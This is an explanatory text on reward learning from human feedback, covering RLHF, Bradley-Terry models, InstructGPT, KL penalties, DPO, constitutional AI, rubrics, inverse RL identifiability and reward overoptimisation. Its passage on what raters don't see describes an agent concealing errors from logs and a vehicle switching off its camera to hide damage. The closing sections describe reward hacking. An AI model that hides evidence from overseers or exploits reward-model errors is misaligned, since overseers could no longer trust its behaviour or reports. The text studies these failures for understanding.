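An officer's judgement could serve directly as the reward, but a policy may need thousands of hours of practice and somebody would have to judge all of it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the idea affordable. They had people judge less than 1% of the behaviour and trained a network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge the rest. Engineers using this method repeat five steps:

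1. They run the current policy and record what it does.
2. They show people pairs of recordings and ask which of the two is better.
3. They fit the reward model to all the choices collected so far.
4. They train the policy, by reinforcement learning, to score well on the reward model.
5. They record the new policy and collect fresh comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting the reward model requires a formula that links rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

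P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

This is noisily rational choice with two options and β set to 1. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

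The engineer measures how badly the reward model predicts each choice with a loss, and training makes the average loss as small as possible:

loss = −ln P(the option the person chose)

If the reward model scores trip A 1.39 points above trip B, it predicts that officers will prefer A 80% of the time. The loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, when an officer prefers A and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, when an officer prefers B. If officers choose A eight times out of ten, the average loss is 0.50. With a gap of 3 points, the model would predict A 95% of the time. The loss would then be only 0.05 for each choice of A but 3.05 for each choice of B, for an average of 0.65. With no gap, the average would be 0.69. The average loss is lowest when the predicted split matches the real one, so fitting the model recovers how strongly officers prefer A as well as which trip they prefer.

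You can't tell from one choice between two clips which moment decided it, so Christiano and colleagues used a reward model that gives each moment its own reward and adds these up over the clip. If clips in which a vehicle scrapes a wall keep losing to otherwise similar clips, training lowers the reward for scraping walls. When people called two clips equally good, they counted half a vote for each, and they dropped pairs that people could not compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps a few mistakes from distorting the model.

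If officers instead give each trip a mark from 1 to 5, the engineer can train the network to predict the mark directly, usually by minimising the squared error. Christiano and colleagues tested a version of this in which a program supplied each clip's true total reward. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. They also found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. An engineer who already has ratings can convert them to comparisons by treating a trip marked 4 as preferred to one marked 2. Both marks should come from the same officer, since one officer's 4 may be another's 3.

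### Simulated robots and Atari games, 2017

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the learner and used only to measure results. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared one- or two-second clips, spending three to five seconds on a typical pair. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the learner to perform nearly as well as policies trained on the real reward.

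Each of the seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons. The policy improved substantially on most games and equalled ordinary reinforcement learning on some. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training with human feedback beat the standard algorithm trained on the game's own score. A car that explores at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it rarely earns points, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

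The researchers then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The task has no obvious reward function, and nobody could have demonstrated it in that body. The evidence for this result is a video, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves, as they did on two of the eight robot tasks. Each result with human feedback on the robot tasks and Atari games came from a single run. The experiments show that the method can work cheaply (about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage for 5,000 comparisons, compared with $25 of computing), but they provide less evidence of how reliably it works.

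The fifth step matters because, when the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of what the game rewarded. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Early clips show a policy that plays badly, so comparing them gives little evidence about which competent ways of playing are better. An army that collected all its comparisons from a vehicle's first week would have the same problem.

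Choosing which pairs to show is harder. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### InstructGPT, 2022

OpenAI applied RLHF to the much broader task of following written instructions. Its language model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. A model trained that way may respond to a request for a story with a list of similar requests, because such lists also occur online. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to correct this. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

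The contractors first wrote good answers for about 13,000 prompts, the requests that users type, and the engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, but these are far from independent. The reward model overfitted when the engineers shuffled the comparisons and treated them as separate, so they processed each ranking as a unit. In the last stage, they trained the imitating model to score well on the reward model, using 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. Jeon and colleagues' experiments favour this order, with demonstrations before comparisons.

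Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. When the engineers added an introduction to GPT-3's prompts, chosen to improve its answers, contractors still preferred InstructGPT's 71% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT models were no less biased than GPT-3 on tests of social stereotypes. The imitation and reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

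The main test judged InstructGPT by contractors' preferences, which it had also been trained to satisfy. As a partial check, OpenAI hired contractors who had supplied no training data, and these new contractors preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did. However, they came from the same suppliers and also judged the answers without knowing how a customer would use them. The original contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted 72% of choices by contractors whose data they were trained on and 70% of choices by contractors left out of training.

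The contractors' instructions also affected the results. OpenAI told them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on questions with a fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned the instruction too broadly. A unit that told its officers to favour cautious driving when rating a vehicle could end up with one that stops at every junction.

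### The penalty for drifting

A policy can raise its score by moving to behaviour unlike anything people have compared, where the reward model is least reliable. InstructGPT's training objective discouraged this with a penalty:

objective = average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. For each behaviour, the engineer takes the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and averages these logarithms over the behaviour that the new policy produces. The result is zero if nothing has changed. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most papers write it as β, but it is unrelated to the β that measures noise in people's choices.

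Suppose the starting policy takes routes A and B equally often, the reward model gives A 1.39 points and B none, and λ is 1. Always taking A earns 1.39 points, but the penalty is 0.69, which leaves 0.69 after rounding. Taking A on 80% of trips earns 1.11 with a penalty of only 0.19, and the remaining 0.92 is the most that any policy can get. In general, the best policy is

π(behaviour) = π₀(behaviour) × exp(R(behaviour) / λ) / Z

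where π₀ is the starting policy and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The effect depends heavily on how common a behaviour was at the start.

| λ | Share of trips on A, if it started at 50% | Share of trips on A, if it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 2% |
| 1 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 14% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The penalty keeps the policy near behaviour on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since the policy could otherwise settle on one high-scoring answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives both reasons for including the penalty. But the penalty also preserves the starting policy's other tendencies. If the vehicle began by imitating drivers who almost never used a safer track, a strong penalty would keep it off that track even when officers clearly preferred it. If the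 starting policy gave the track zero probability, no reward could raise that probability. A weak penalty gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

The penalty also did not prevent every side effect of training. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Strengthening the penalty lowered the reward without fully restoring these skills. Mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text restored most of them with little reduction in reward.

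### Training without a separate reward model

The pipeline so far requires engineers to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning, which is expensive and often unstable for a large language model. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They started from the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

R(behaviour) = λ ln[π(behaviour) / π₀(behaviour)] + λ ln Z

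This looks useless at first, because calculating Z means adding up a term for every possible answer to a prompt. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and Z is the same for two answers to the same prompt. It therefore cancels:

R(A) − R(B) = λ ln[π(A) / π₀(A)] − λ ln[π(B) / π₀(B)]

The right-hand side contains only the probabilities of the current and starting policies, so the engineer can put it straight into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjust the policy to minimise that loss. Suppose the vehicle started at 50:50, λ is 1, and the current policy takes route A 80% of the time. The implied gap is ln 1.6 − ln 0.4, or 1.39. This corresponds to a predicted 80% preference for A among officers, with the same losses of 0.22 and 1.61 as before. Each training step makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and the change is largest where the policy's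 implied ranking is most wrong.

In tests on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and holding short dialogues. Engineers have since adopted it widely. But in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which brings back the problem of the endless Pong rallies. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified setting in which people follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. They proved that halving the error can take four times as many comparisons when all of them come from the starting model, but that each halving takes only a fixed number more when engineers collect new comparisons from each updated model. Fresh comparisons also worked better in their experiments on language models.

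DPO also does not produce a separate reward model, which an army might need. A separate reward is easier to inspect, and Leike and colleagues add that engineers can later replace the learner with a better one. With DPO, the reward exists only as a ratio between two policies, so if the unit changes vehicles or moves to another valley, it has no separate reward to use for retraining.

### AI judges, written principles and automatic checks

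Reward models, the KL penalty and DPO are still the core of the subject in the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The source of the judgements has changed most since InstructGPT.

Developers can use another language model in place of human raters. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained an assistant to be less harmful using a short list of human-written principles and no human labels of harm. TDWI (2026), a data and AI education company, describes two phases. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against the principles and rewrites it, and engineers train it to imitate the revised answers. In the second, the model produces pairs of answers, another model chooses the one in each pair that fits the principles better, and training on those choices proceeds much as in RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*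 (2026) reports that AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback and that early studies found it performed about as well or better on benchmarks. Those results do not show that an AI judge would agree with experienced officers about a difficult trip.

The written principles have since become much longer. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) notes that earlier versions listed standalone rules, whereas this one explains the reasoning behind each principle to help the model handle unanticipated situations. Anthropic uses the document in training to generate example conversations and to rank answers. It also contains some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons.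 Anthropic treats it as the final authority, and all other training should be consistent with it. A transport unit could similarly have a language model read the logs of two trips and choose the one that complied better with the unit's standing orders.

For mathematics and programming, engineers often don't need a judge. A program checks whether the answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and the reward is 1 or 0. *PaperGym* (2026) calls this the dominant way to train models to reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says the check takes almost no computation, always returns the same score, and is harder to exploit than a learned reward. It also says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked. On the supply run, a program with a map and a GPS log could verify that the vehicle arrived by noon and stayed out of a forbidden zone, but not that saving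 an hour justified the damage to a crop.

Engineers try to cover such cases with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model marks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a checkable reward as a rubric with a single criterion. A rubric for the vehicle might give 5 points for arriving on time, 3 for keeping off crops and 2 for letting civilian traffic pass. A trip that met only the first two criteria would score 8 out of 10. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that one group found that using automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

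Rubrics make it easier to see what a system is learning to do, but somebody has to choose the criteria and weights, which brings back part of the problem of writing a reward by hand. The example rubric above subtracts 3 points for crossing crops, whether the vehicle clips the corner of a field or flattens all of it. The marks also depend on the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a strong dependence on the judge's quality as a drawback of extending training beyond answers that a program can check.

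### What people still decide

These methods need fewer judgements from people, but each judgement affects more of the training. A contractor who misjudges a pair of answers adds one bad comparison to tens of thousands, but a badly worded principle affects every pair the AI judge applies it to. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* observes that the principles in constitutional AI are specific enough to carry some of their designers' preferences, whereas the instructions to human raters are usually much vaguer.

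Even fully automatic checks depend on people's earlier decisions about which problems the model should practise on, which answers count as correct and what the tests should cover. People also choose the model that acts as judge, which has itself learned from human writing, and they may help check the result. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combined a rubric, an overall score and coded checks into one reward, then compared the trained models' answers using several AI judges and three people who were not experts. According to the paper, stronger conclusions would need a larger study with experts. For specialised work, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, propose that subject-matter experts guide the rubrics. An army would need similar help from logistics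 officers, since a general-purpose language model has little basis for deciding how late a delivery of blood can acceptably be.

### Judging compared with demonstrating

Unlike IRL, comparisons work when nobody can do the task well, and they let the engineer choose the question. The driver's record did not separate the penalties for time and crops, but an engineer can ask officers to compare route A with a simulated three-hour detour that also avoids the farmland. If officers prefer A 73% of the time, the gap is about 1 point, which is the penalty for the extra hour. The gap of 1.39 between routes A and B then puts the penalty for a kilometre of crops at about 0.80 points. This assumes that the officers have the same priorities as the driver and are equally consistent.

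The disadvantage is that people judge only what they are shown. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for excessive joint force from their simulated robots' standard rewards because a person watching a clip can't see those forces. An officer watching a video of the supply vehicle would likewise miss wear on the axles, and perhaps the crops behind the camera. The officer may also not know what the vehicle was carrying or what happened afterwards, whereas a driver knows the vehicle is carrying blood and has to live with the consequences of arriving late. Longer recordings with maps and cargo lists would help, but each comparison would then take more of the officer's time.

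Judging is also not always easier than doing. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. If a vehicle reports that a bridge ahead is safe, an officer who knows nothing about the bridge cannot tell whether "safe" is a better answer than "unsafe". They think requiring an explanation helps, because checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one. The officer could compare the vehicle's stated reasons with its camera images, if the images show the part of the bridge that matters.

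## Checking what the evidence leaves undetermined

The driver's record showed only that route A, which takes an hour longer, scores 1.39 points above route B, with its 3 km of farmland. If an hour costs t points and a kilometre of farmland costs f, then:

3f − t = 1.39

The earlier driver with t = 1 and f = 0.80 fits this equation, and so does one with t = 0 and f = 0.46, who doesn't care about time. More trips on the same two routes would not tell the two drivers apart. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would single it out, so this one is not identifiable from trips on A and B.

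This does no harm while the vehicle only chooses between A and B. But suppose the unit moves to a valley with two roads, one that takes three hours and avoids all farmland, and one that takes an hour and crosses 2 km of it.

| Weights | Slow road: 3 hours, no farmland | Fast road: 1 hour, 2 km of farmland | Better road |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1, f = 0.80 | −3.00 | −2.60 | Fast |
| t = 0, f = 0.46 | 0 | −0.92 | Slow |

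The choice of road changes at the point where an hour and a kilometre carry the same penalty, about 0.69 points each. The engineer needs to know only whether the penalty for an hour is above or below that value, but the old record contains no information about this.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even an engineer who watched the driver at every junction could not recover the reward exactly, because some changes to a reward don't affect behaviour. The simplest is adding a constant. If every trip earns an extra 10 points, the differences between trips stay the same. The bonus has to be per trip, because an extra point per minute would favour slow trips. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves the best road unchanged, and doubling t and f affects the driver's choices in the same way as doubling β. The scale matters only when an engineer combines the reward with something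 else, such as the KL penalty, which has less influence when rewards are large.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and s′ is the next state. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the outpost in kilometres, and γ is 1. The vehicle then gains a point for every kilometre it gets closer and loses a point for every kilometre it moves away. If the depot is 40 km from the outpost, every completed trip gains exactly 40 points, whichever road it takes, because the potentials along the way cancel.

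Designers use shaping to encourage progress without changing which policy is best. The boat in Coast Runners could not have exploited such a bonus by circling, because each lap would have returned it to the potential it started with. But shaping makes a reward harder to infer from behaviour, because the driver's choices look the same whether the driver values every kilometre of progress or only the arrival.

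Another kind of ambiguity arises when an action has an uncertain outcome. Suppose a vehicle that tries to cross a muddy ford gets through 90% of the time. One reward gives 0 points for getting through and −10 for getting stuck. Another gives −1 in either case. Both average −1, so they lead to the same choices. If the army then fits better tyres and the vehicle gets through 99% of the time, the first reward averages −0.1 and the second is still −1. If a detour scores −0.5, a vehicle with the first reward would now cross the ford, while a vehicle with the second would still take the detour.

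### Familiar roads and new ones

Whether these ambiguities matter depends on where the engineer uses the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly what each common model of behaviour leaves undetermined. If people really choose according to the noisily rational or maximum entropy model, unlimited data leave only shaping and the trade-offs between uncertain outcomes undetermined. Neither changes how the reward ranks policies in the same environment, so the learned reward is as good as the true one for that task. If the engineer assumes a perfect driver, the data still reveal the best policies but usually not how the others compare, because a driver who always takes A never shows whether B or C is the better second choice.

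The engineer can also move the starting point safely, for example to a new depot on the same road network. The guarantee fails if the effects of an action change, or if the vehicle discounts the future differently. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, the maximum. After either change, two rewards that fitted the old data perfectly can be at distance 1. Changing the effects of actions in a single state is enough.

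The discount factor can do this because the potentials cancel only when the vehicle adds up its rewards with the same γ that appears in the shaping formula. If the learned reward includes shaping for γ = 0.99 and the vehicle uses 0.98, each state after the first keeps a leftover reward of 0.01 × Φ(s). If the potential at a lay-by were 1,000, the vehicle would earn about 10 points for every minute it parked there. The driver's choices do not limit the size of Φ, so the leftover could outweigh the real reward even if the two discount factors were much closer.

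These proofs concern the worst reward that fits the data, and an algorithm may well return a better one. When Baur and colleagues changed the gravity and wind in their landing task, policies retrained on some of the learned rewards still performed fairly well. An engineer can also rule out many bad rewards by restricting what the reward depends on. If it depends only on hours and kilometres of farmland, it can't contain a large potential at a lay-by, but this restriction helps only if the true reward also depends on nothing else.

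### Values and mistakes

The example so far assumes that the engineer knows how the driver turns values into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The planner is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

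A driver who always chooses route A may be a good planner who wants to spare the crops. The driver could also want to ruin the crops but plan so badly that they choose the worst option every time. Or the driver may want nothing and take route A out of habit, or value making exactly these turns of the wheel for their own sake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. Observing the driver on more roads need not help, because an explanation of this kind can fit the driver's behaviour on every road.

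When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that works here, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must reproduce the driver's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The habit explanation is that description and almost nothing else, so it is about as simple as possible. The explanation with the crop-hating driver needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one, one for the reward and one for the planner, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

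They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the habit explanation, so a preference for simplicity would count against the sensible one. A full account of a person's errors has to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, though they argue that this would not be true of reasonable languages.

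They conclude that inferring what someone wants requires "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Asking the driver doesn't avoid the problem, because the answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. The researchers cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

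The argument would defeat a method that claimed to assume nothing about people. Every method an army could use makes some assumption about them. Assuming noisily rational choice, for example, immediately rules out a driver who plans as badly as possible. But the argument also means that a good fit to the data can't show that the assumption is correct.

### How wrong the model of behaviour can be

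Nobody expects real drivers to follow the noisily rational formula exactly, so an engineer needs to know how far they can depart from it before the inference fails. Skalse and Abate (2023) answered this for unlimited data from one environment. If the engineer assumes a perfect driver, any departure from that assumption can make the inference fail. If the engineer assumes noisily rational choice, the inference will still find the best policy as long as the driver sometimes takes every available action and takes the best ones most often. The ranking of all policies will still be correct if only the value of β is wrong, but any other departure from the formula can lead to a wrong ranking.

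A wrong β is tolerable with unlimited data of one kind, because it only changes the scale of the reward. With ten trips, or with demonstrations and comparisons combined, it also determines how much weight the engineer gives to each odd choice, so overestimating β can still do serious harm, as found earlier.

That analysis counted any difference in ranking, however small, as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the size of the error on the scale from 0 to 1. They found that assuming even a slightly wrong discount factor γ can put the learned reward at least 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. This is a problem because engineers usually pick γ somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

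A small mistake about the effects of actions can do as much damage. Suppose the drivers avoid a bridge because they know it is sometimes closed, but the engineer's map shows it as always open. The engineer will infer that the drivers dislike bridges, and the vehicle will then avoid usable bridges in the next valley.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred ranking. If a driver takes route A on 51% of trips, the inferred reward slightly favours A, and at 49% it slightly favours B. If the driver's choices reliably reflect their preferences, the routes are nearly tied and either would do. But a driver who cares a great deal about the route and chooses very erratically would produce the same record.

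Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL may be unable to guarantee accurate inferences about what people want in real situations. They show that large errors are possible but don't estimate how often they occur. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards, or using a less strict measure of distance, might give better results. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which misspecified models produced large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. So improving the model of the driver is worthwhile even though nobody can perfect it.

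### What raters don't see

Officers who compare recordings introduce a different error, because they judge only what appears in the recording. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the example of a software agent that installs programs and can keep error messages out of the log that a person reads. A run with a hidden error then leaves the same log as a run without one, so the person has to guess which happened. The guess depends on how suspicious the person is, which may vary with the kind of log.

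The supply vehicle could have the same problem if it can drive with its rear camera off. Suppose crop damage lowers a trip's score by 3 points and shows up only on that camera. An officer who thinks that one in ten clean-looking recordings conceals damage will score such recordings −0.3 on average. A trip that damages crops off camera then scores −0.3 instead of −3, so in training the vehicle gains 2.7 points by switching the camera off. If the officer had forgotten that the camera could be off, the vehicle would gain the full 3 points.

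Suspicion also causes an error. A trip that did no damage still scores −0.3, so the vehicle could raise its score by making a small detour to film undamaged fields. Collecting more comparisons won't correct either error, because the good and bad trips look identical to the officer.

An officer may also have all the relevant information but fail to notice some of it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is easy to miss. The Bradley-Terry model takes an even split between two trips to mean that they are about equally good. But officers would also split evenly if one trip had ruined the medical supplies and they missed the only evidence of it, on page six of the cargo log.

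Xing's model multiplies the reward gap by the attention that a comparison receives:

log-odds of the choice = default + attention × reward gap

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two choices' probabilities. The default covers habits such as favouring whichever recording comes first. If attention varies between pairs, the fitted reward can rank the wrong trip first even when most officers choose the better trip in every pair. Suppose trip A is better than B, and B is better than C. The difference between B and C is obvious on video, but A's advantages appear mostly in the logs. Officers compare each pair 100 times.

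| Comparison | Choices for the better trip | Choices for the worse trip |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 60 | B: 40 |
| A and C | A: 60 | C: 40 |
| B and C | B: 88 | C: 12 |

When every pair is compared the same number of times, the Bradley-Terry model ranks trips by total wins. B has 128 wins and A has 120, so the reward model ranks B first, although a majority preferred A to both of the others.

Xing also looked for signs of this problem in people's votes between language models on the website Chatbot Arena. No single set of scores could account for the results, even allowing for chance. But the misfit was small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. It could also have come from combining the votes of people who wanted different things. The data are consistent with limited attention but don't establish it as the cause.

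### What better practice can fix

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that better practice can fix from those it cannot. An army can apply the same distinction here, starting with the missing information about time and crops.

Trips on other roads can supply it. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues (2021) with showing that data from several environments reduce the ambiguity. On the new valley's two roads, a driver with t = 1 and f = 0.80 would take the fast road on about 60% of trips, and one with t = 0 and f = 0.46 would take it on about 28%. Thirty trips would usually be enough to tell them apart. The engineer would then have a second equation, 2t − 2f = 0.41 for the first driver, and could solve for both weights.

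This assumes that the driver has the same values and is equally consistent in both valleys. If shelling makes everyone hurry in the second valley, t has changed and the two equations no longer describe the same reward. Observing the driver on new roads also can't reveal a mistake that the driver makes everywhere.

Some of the raters' errors have practical remedies too. The army can set the rear camera to stay on and give officers the cargo logs along with the video. Limited attention is harder to remedy, because choices alone can't distinguish a small reward gap from a large one that people overlooked. Collecting more labels is also expensive, since Xing's lower bound on the number needed to find the better of two options roughly quadruples when attention halves.

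Xing suggests recording how long people take to answer. In an existing data set, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but the response time gave some. Using this method with officers assumes that they hesitate because the comparison is difficult, not because they are tired or interrupted. Judging angles is also very different from judging whether an hour was worth a farmer's crop.

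### What someone has to assume

Better data collection can't settle which of the driver's choices were mistakes, so the engineer has to make explicit assumptions about human error. Suppose the driver wrongly believes that route A takes an hour and a half. The choices then imply 3f − 0.5t = 1.39, and with t = 1 the weight on a kilometre of farmland falls from 0.80 to 0.63. The record of trips is the same whether or not the driver has this false belief. The engineer could ask the driver how long route A takes, but would then be assuming that the answer matches what the driver believed when choosing.

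Researchers have built models for some common departures from rationality, including risk aversion and overvaluing immediate rewards. Each model helps if the engineer has correctly identified the error people make. Other researchers have tried to learn the pattern of errors from data, but Skalse and Abate report that an attempt by Shah and colleagues (2019) ran into significant practical difficulties.

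A less specific assumption is a limit on how badly each person performs. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward under which each demonstrator's total is within a stated amount of the best possible, and call the result a feasible reward set. Each reward in the set must be compatible with all the demonstrators, so adding people can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. The method doesn't need the noisily rational formula, and it can work even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided their combined experience covers enough of the task.

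Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one of them. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward, so lower scores are better. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, their method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. Maximum entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it learned to reward the longer route most demonstrators took. In a test with a small language model, five demonstrators could each use one of five arithmetic tools. The reward learned from all five was higher for a perfect answer than for a nearly perfect one 75% of the time.

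The set still contains useless rewards, such as one that gives every action the same score. Kim and colleagues pick the reward in the set that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse. Their method also requires a limit on each demonstrator's error, which they suggest tuning by trial when nobody knows the right value.

The choice of limit can decide the outcome. To apply the method to the supply driver, the engineer scales the weights so that t and f add up to 1. If route A is better, the driver gives up the gap between the routes on two trips in ten, for an average loss of 0.2 × (3f − t) points per trip. The loss is about 0.15 under the first pair of weights from the start of this section and 0.6 under the second. With a limit of 0.18, the first pair stays in the set, the second drops out, and every remaining reward favours the fast road in the new valley.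 With a limit of 0.3, some rewards in the set favour one road and some favour the other. With a limit of 0.1, both of the original pairs drop out, so if either was correct, the engineer has excluded the correct weights. The trips alone can't establish which limit is right, so someone who knows the drivers has to set it and be able to defend it.

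## Training on a learned reward without exploiting its errors

A reward model can predict officers' choices well and still be a poor target for training. Its accuracy is an average over trips like those the officers compared, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the trip that scores highest. That trip may be excellent, or it may be a bad one that the reward model overrates. Overoptimisation means training so hard on a learned reward that the score keeps rising while the system gets worse at what people wanted. Researchers also call this reward hacking, mostly when a system has found a particular trick, as the boat in Coast Runners did.

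### Why training finds the errors

Suppose the quality of the supply vehicle's possible trips varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model adds random errors of the same size. If an engineer generates 100 trips and picks the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 points above average, but the trip itself will be only about 1.8 points better than average. The engineer has selected for lucky errors as much as for quality. With 1,000 trips the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors that are independent of quality, when both follow a bell curve:

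expected true gain = gain in score × V(quality) / [V(quality) + V(errors)]

where V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Errors like these make the score too optimistic, but the true result still improves whenever the score does.

The true result falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the behaviour that people judged. For example, the better trips that officers compared may have had little hard braking, because good drivers see trouble coming. The reward model could then treat braking itself as bad. A policy trained on it would first learn to slow down early, which is an improvement, and later learn not to brake even when a farmer's goats are in the road. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind caused most of the declines they measured. In other experiments, they had seen optimised language models write very long answers where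 people would have preferred short ones.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues studied how far a policy can move before the decline starts. Human judges would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, and optimised a language model against each one. They then scored the results with the large reward model and treated its scores as the true ones.

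They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The researchers measured drift from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the true score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

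Here α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. Both depend on the reward model, so the position of the peak does too. The true score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further and gain more before the true score fell.

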